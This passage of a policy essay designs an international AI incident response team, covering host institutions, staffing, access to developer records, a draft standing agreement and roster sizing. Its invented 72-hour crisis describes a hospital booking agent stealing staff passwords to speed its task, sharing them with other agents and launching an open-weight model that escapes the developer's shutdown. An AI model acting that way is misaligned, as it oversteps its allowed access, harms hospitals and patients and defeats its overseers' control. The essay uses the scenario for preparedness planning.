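| Existing cyber teams | Strong on networks, weaker on AI models | Good in victims' systems, poor at developers | Strong where governments already know them | Fast at many national teams, slower if a council must approve |
| AI institutes | Strong on models, but uneven | Agreements with some developers | Public bodies, but few members and no China | No published duty to answer at night |
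| UN body | Would have to borrow most experts | Depends on states and companies | Broadest | Slow to set up, possibly quick afterwards |
| Company-staffed reserve | Best on the companies' own models | Direct, but only at participating companies | Weakest | Fast if contracts set deadlines |

Existing cyber teams are a natural choice because many of the AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins. In its slides for NIST, the Frontier Model Forum advises governments to build on existing institutions for incident response. A separate AI team could duplicate the work of CSIRTs and leave victims unsure whom to call.

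This objection is a good reason to keep the AI team small. The national CSIRT should remain the victim's contact and run the response inside the network. The AI team should join only if the case requires the developer's records or people who know how to investigate a model. The CSIRT wouldn't need the AI team for an ordinary phishing email that someone wrote with a chatbot.

The response to WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, shows the value of having a technical body already in place. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the newly founded National Cyber Security Centre was able to coordinate the response because of its expertise. Yet it was an independent researcher who stopped the spread, by buying a domain name, and a roster limited to government employees would have excluded that researcher.

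Wilkinson and colleagues prefer the network of AI institutes, partly because the institutes have agreements with developers. But the institutes are not interchangeable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Britain's institute concentrated on frontier models, while Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications.

Developers also give the institutes access voluntarily, partly because the institutes don't enforce rules. The experts at the London meeting worried that enforcement powers would damage this relationship. A team at the institutes should therefore help contain an incident and leave fines and prosecutions to others.

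A UN body could accept requests from countries outside any alliance. It could also act quickly, even though UN negotiations are slow. WHO, for example, sends outbreak experts without asking its members to vote on each mission. But WHO has a large staff, binding health regulations and hundreds of partner institutions, and building the equivalent for AI would take years.

AI companies employ the people who know each model best. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident response as real-time, operational work to contain an incident and recover from it, which is what a cross-border reserve of experts would do. But if the Forum's members ran the reserve, they would be investigating themselves or their competitors. A government could reasonably doubt a report that cleared a company if that company's own employees wrote it.

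The AI institutes are the best place to start, provided their governments pay for duty officers who can respond at any hour. CSIRTs would be the local partners, and companies would supply records and answer questions. A UN office could pass on requests from countries outside the founding group. The team would still lack access to developers in countries that stayed out. If China stayed out, an American request about a Chinese model might have to go through the new US–China channel.

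### Who would be on the team

A team of 12 could work around the clock in three eight-hour shifts of four people. Each shift would have a leader, a model investigator, a network investigator and a specialist. One specialist would cover cloud systems, another law, and the third the affected sector, such as hospitals or electricity. All three would be on call outside their shifts.

Model investigators read an agent's transcripts and replay what it did. Network investigators find out which systems it entered. Network records might show that the agent used a stolen password, for example, while the transcript shows that it found the password in a file left by another agent.

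WHO checks medical teams before a disaster, and the host body could similarly vet AI experts before a crisis. It could give candidates the records of a past incident and see whether they find the cause and how well they explain it to an official who isn't an engineer. Governments would also have to accept each other's background checks, or each new crisis would start with weeks of waiting for security clearances.

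Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because developers employ many of the best model investigators. Nobody should judge an incident involving a company that employs them, pays them or has given them shares, or that employed or paid them in the past two years. This includes the company that built the affected product. The developer's engineers can still explain how the model works and carry out the team's requests.

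Employees of rival developers have the right skills, but they could learn valuable secrets or have a reason to make a competitor look careless. The team could assign them to the victim's network records and leave the developer's files to experts from institutes, universities and independent evaluators.

### Access to records

The team would start remotely, because the evidence is usually in several places. It would need the victim's network records and the developer's transcripts. It may also need to ask the company behind the product what instructions and tools it gave the agent, and ask the cloud company who rented the servers.

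Contracts between these companies often prevent them from seeing each other's data, according to the London meeting's summary. Investigators may also not know where else the same system is running. In their first request to the developer, they should therefore ask for a list of other customers at risk, even if only the developer contacts those customers.

Developers will reasonably object that transcripts and models contain trade secrets, but the team rarely needs its own copy. It could read the relevant transcripts in a locked online workspace that the developer runs, and watch the developer's staff replay the incident at its request. The workspace would block downloads and record every search. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a developer can accept outside investigators, although it came after the emergency.

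Host governments similarly fear espionage, because an expert who helps protect a power grid also learns how to attack it. The host can limit this risk by giving the team read-only copies, removing data it doesn't need, pairing each visitor with a local colleague and rejecting anyone it distrusts. These measures would not stop a skilled spy from remembering what they read. A government may prefer to search its most sensitive systems itself and show the team only the results.

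### Actions for the host and the developer

The team would do better to start in an advisory role, although Wilkinson and colleagues want one that can also act. Governments would agree to an advisory team sooner, and a visiting expert usually can't take the most decisive actions anyway.

The host state and the owners of its systems should decide when to disconnect a machine, replace passwords, restore services and warn the public. The host should also decide whether to blame anyone. The developer should be the one to suspend a model, cancel an account, change safeguards or lock away the version involved. If the host wants the team to take an action itself, such as removing an agent from a server, the host should give written permission for that action only.

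Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are an exception. Özcan and colleagues emphasise that developers cannot recall them after release. Nobody can switch off every copy, so the response has to focus on the servers running the model and the systems it is attacking. The original developer can still help by explaining the model's weaknesses.

### Minimum terms of a standing agreement

The nuclear assistance convention already has usable rules on command, liability and cost. An AI agreement also has to cover the developer, which is neither the requesting state nor the assisting party. A short version of such an agreement could read as follows:

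1. Each member names an office that can request and accept the team at any hour. A member may ask for help even if the developer and the servers are in another country.
2. The host body answers within two hours. The requesting state sees the experts' names and employers and may reject anyone without giving a reason.
3. The requesting state directs the work on its territory and systems. The team leader may withdraw an expert who is in danger or whom someone asks to break the law.
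4. The team reads records and gives advice. It changes a system only with written permission from the requesting state and the system's owner.
5. Each member makes sure that frontier developers on its territory answer at any hour, save the relevant records within an hour of a request and give the team access within four hours.
6. The team uses what it learns only for this incident. It reports new weaknesses to whoever can fix them, and no government may use them for spying or attacks.
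7. The team deletes its copies after 90 days, unless a court or the requesting state needs them as evidence.
8. The requesting state covers damage from honest mistakes, including claims from third countries. The assisting party covers deliberate harm and gross negligence.
9. The assisting parties pay for the first 14 days. A common fund pays for longer missions to poorer states and covers their share of any damage.
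10. The requesting state and the host body publish the main dates, the cause and the lessons within six months. They may leave out personal data, trade secrets and weaknesses that nobody has fixed.

The fifth term is the hardest because an agreement between governments does not by itself bind a private company. Governments also need national laws or contracts. Ortega would give a government agency the authority to obtain information from a developer after an incident. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to request data and impose temporary restrictions, subject to courts and public scrutiny. A developer that believes a request is too broad should be able to challenge it, but should save the records in the meantime.

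The eighth term protects helpers less than the nuclear convention does, under which the host normally bears liability even when helpers are grossly negligent. Experts should still be willing to join, because an advisory team takes fewer risks than people working at a damaged reactor.

Poorer states have good reason to distrust a system that starts with allies. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest starting with intelligence groups such as the G7, the EU and the Five Eyes. That would leave out most of Africa and Latin America, even though AI products and open-weight models reach those regions too. They also mention ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which would widen the group somewhat.

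The founders could accept requests from any country on the first day, even if full membership took longer. They could also pay for training and reserve places on the roster for experts from countries without an AI institute. In return, the team would get people who know the local languages, laws and computer systems. Experts at the London meeting similarly wanted middle powers and governments from the Global South to coordinate their positions before major negotiations.

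### An invented crisis from hour 0 to hour 72

In this hypothetical example, a frontier AI developer similar to those in the United States is based in country A. Hospitals in countries B and C use a booking agent built on its model. B has a capable computer security incident response team (CSIRT), but neither B nor C has anyone who has investigated an AI model. All three countries have signed the agreement.

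| Hour | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The booking agent starts copying staff passwords to get around delays in its task. | |
| 2 | A hospital notices strange logins, disconnects the agent and switches to paper. | Hospital in B |
| 4 | The CSIRT recognises an AI agent and asks the developer to save its records. | B |
| 5 | B alerts the team's duty officer and C, which finds the same logins in three hospitals. | B and C |
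| 6 | Both countries request the team under the standing terms. | B and C |
| 8 | The first shift is ready. B has rejected one expert, who used to work for the booking company. | Host body |
| 9 | The team starts reading network records, and the developer opens the transcripts. | Team and developer |
| 12 | The team finds that the agents share stolen passwords through a common notes file. The developer suspends the agent for every customer. | Team and developer |
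| 16 | C still sees new logins. The team traces them to rented servers in A, where one agent had set up an open-weight model. | Team |
| 18 | The cloud company isolates the servers and keeps a copy as evidence. | Cloud company, at A's request |
| 30 | Two experts arrive in C because its law does not let two hospitals send patient records abroad. | Team |
| 40 | In most replays the agent copies passwords again, so the developer keeps it suspended. | Team and developer |
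| 48 | Hospitals have replaced their passwords and start to reconnect, beginning with intensive care. | B and C |
| 72 | The team hands over a list of remaining weaknesses. The two experts stay in C for another week. | Team, B and C |

The response time is nine hours: two for detection, three for notification, one for consent, two for mobilisation and one for access. The standing agreement saves the most time at the consent stage. ENISA has 48 hours to answer a request for the EU's private responders. If consent had taken that long, outside help would have started at hour 56.

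Nine hours is far too slow to stop an agent that can copy thousands of passwords in minutes, and no team of people could act in time. In this example, the hospital prevents more harm by disconnecting the agent at hour 2 than the team does all day.

The first defence therefore has to be automatic or local. Microsoft recommends an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity by a high-risk system. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar shutdown tools. Hospitals and power companies should also have advance permission to disconnect an agent without waiting for a ministry.

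The team handles problems that remain after the first shutdown. At hour 12 it explains how the agents spread, and at hour 16 it finds an agent that the developer's shutdown missed. Real incidents, such as the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, have also lasted long enough for this kind of work.

Communication could fail too. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker asks who would keep channels between governments open if the normal ones were compromised. In this crisis, the agents have hospital passwords and may be able to read hospital email. The responders should have a separate phone list and messaging system, and test both before a crisis.

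The team's work is easier in this example because the hospital detects the agent quickly, the developer cooperates and all three governments trust each other. If the developer in A refused to open its records at hour 9, the team could still help B and C close their networks, but it might not learn about the shared notes file until much later. Exercises should include such a refusal so that A's officials find out whether their legal powers work.

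### How many experts the roster needs

The number of people on a roster depends on how many of them are free. As an illustration, suppose a team needs 12 experts and one in four is available at any time:

12 ÷ 1/4 = 48

With 48 people, the host body would have 12 available on average. If each person's availability is independent of the others', the chance of having at least 12 is only a little over half. Getting the right mix of skills as well is harder still. If 12 of the 48 are model investigators and a team needs three, there is about a 39% chance that fewer than three will be free.

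Fixed standby periods would solve much of this problem. The host body could divide the 48 people into four complete teams, each on call for three months a year. Employers would agree in advance to release team members during those months. The host body would then have one team available at any time instead of depending on who happened to be free, although it would still need a few substitutes for illness.

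Conflicts of interest increase the number of experts needed. If a quarter of the experts could not work on a particular incident because of their ties to the companies involved, the roster would need 64 people to leave 48 available. Two simultaneous crises would double the original figure to 96, before allowing for conflicts.

Finding that many qualified people may be difficult, and hiring them away from developers would be expensive. The institutes could instead use the records of closed cases to train network investigators from CSIRTs to read transcripts and replay incidents. Former employees of developers could join after a waiting period. The host body could start with one team of 12 and test it by calling the members without warning at two in the morning and counting how many are working an hour later.
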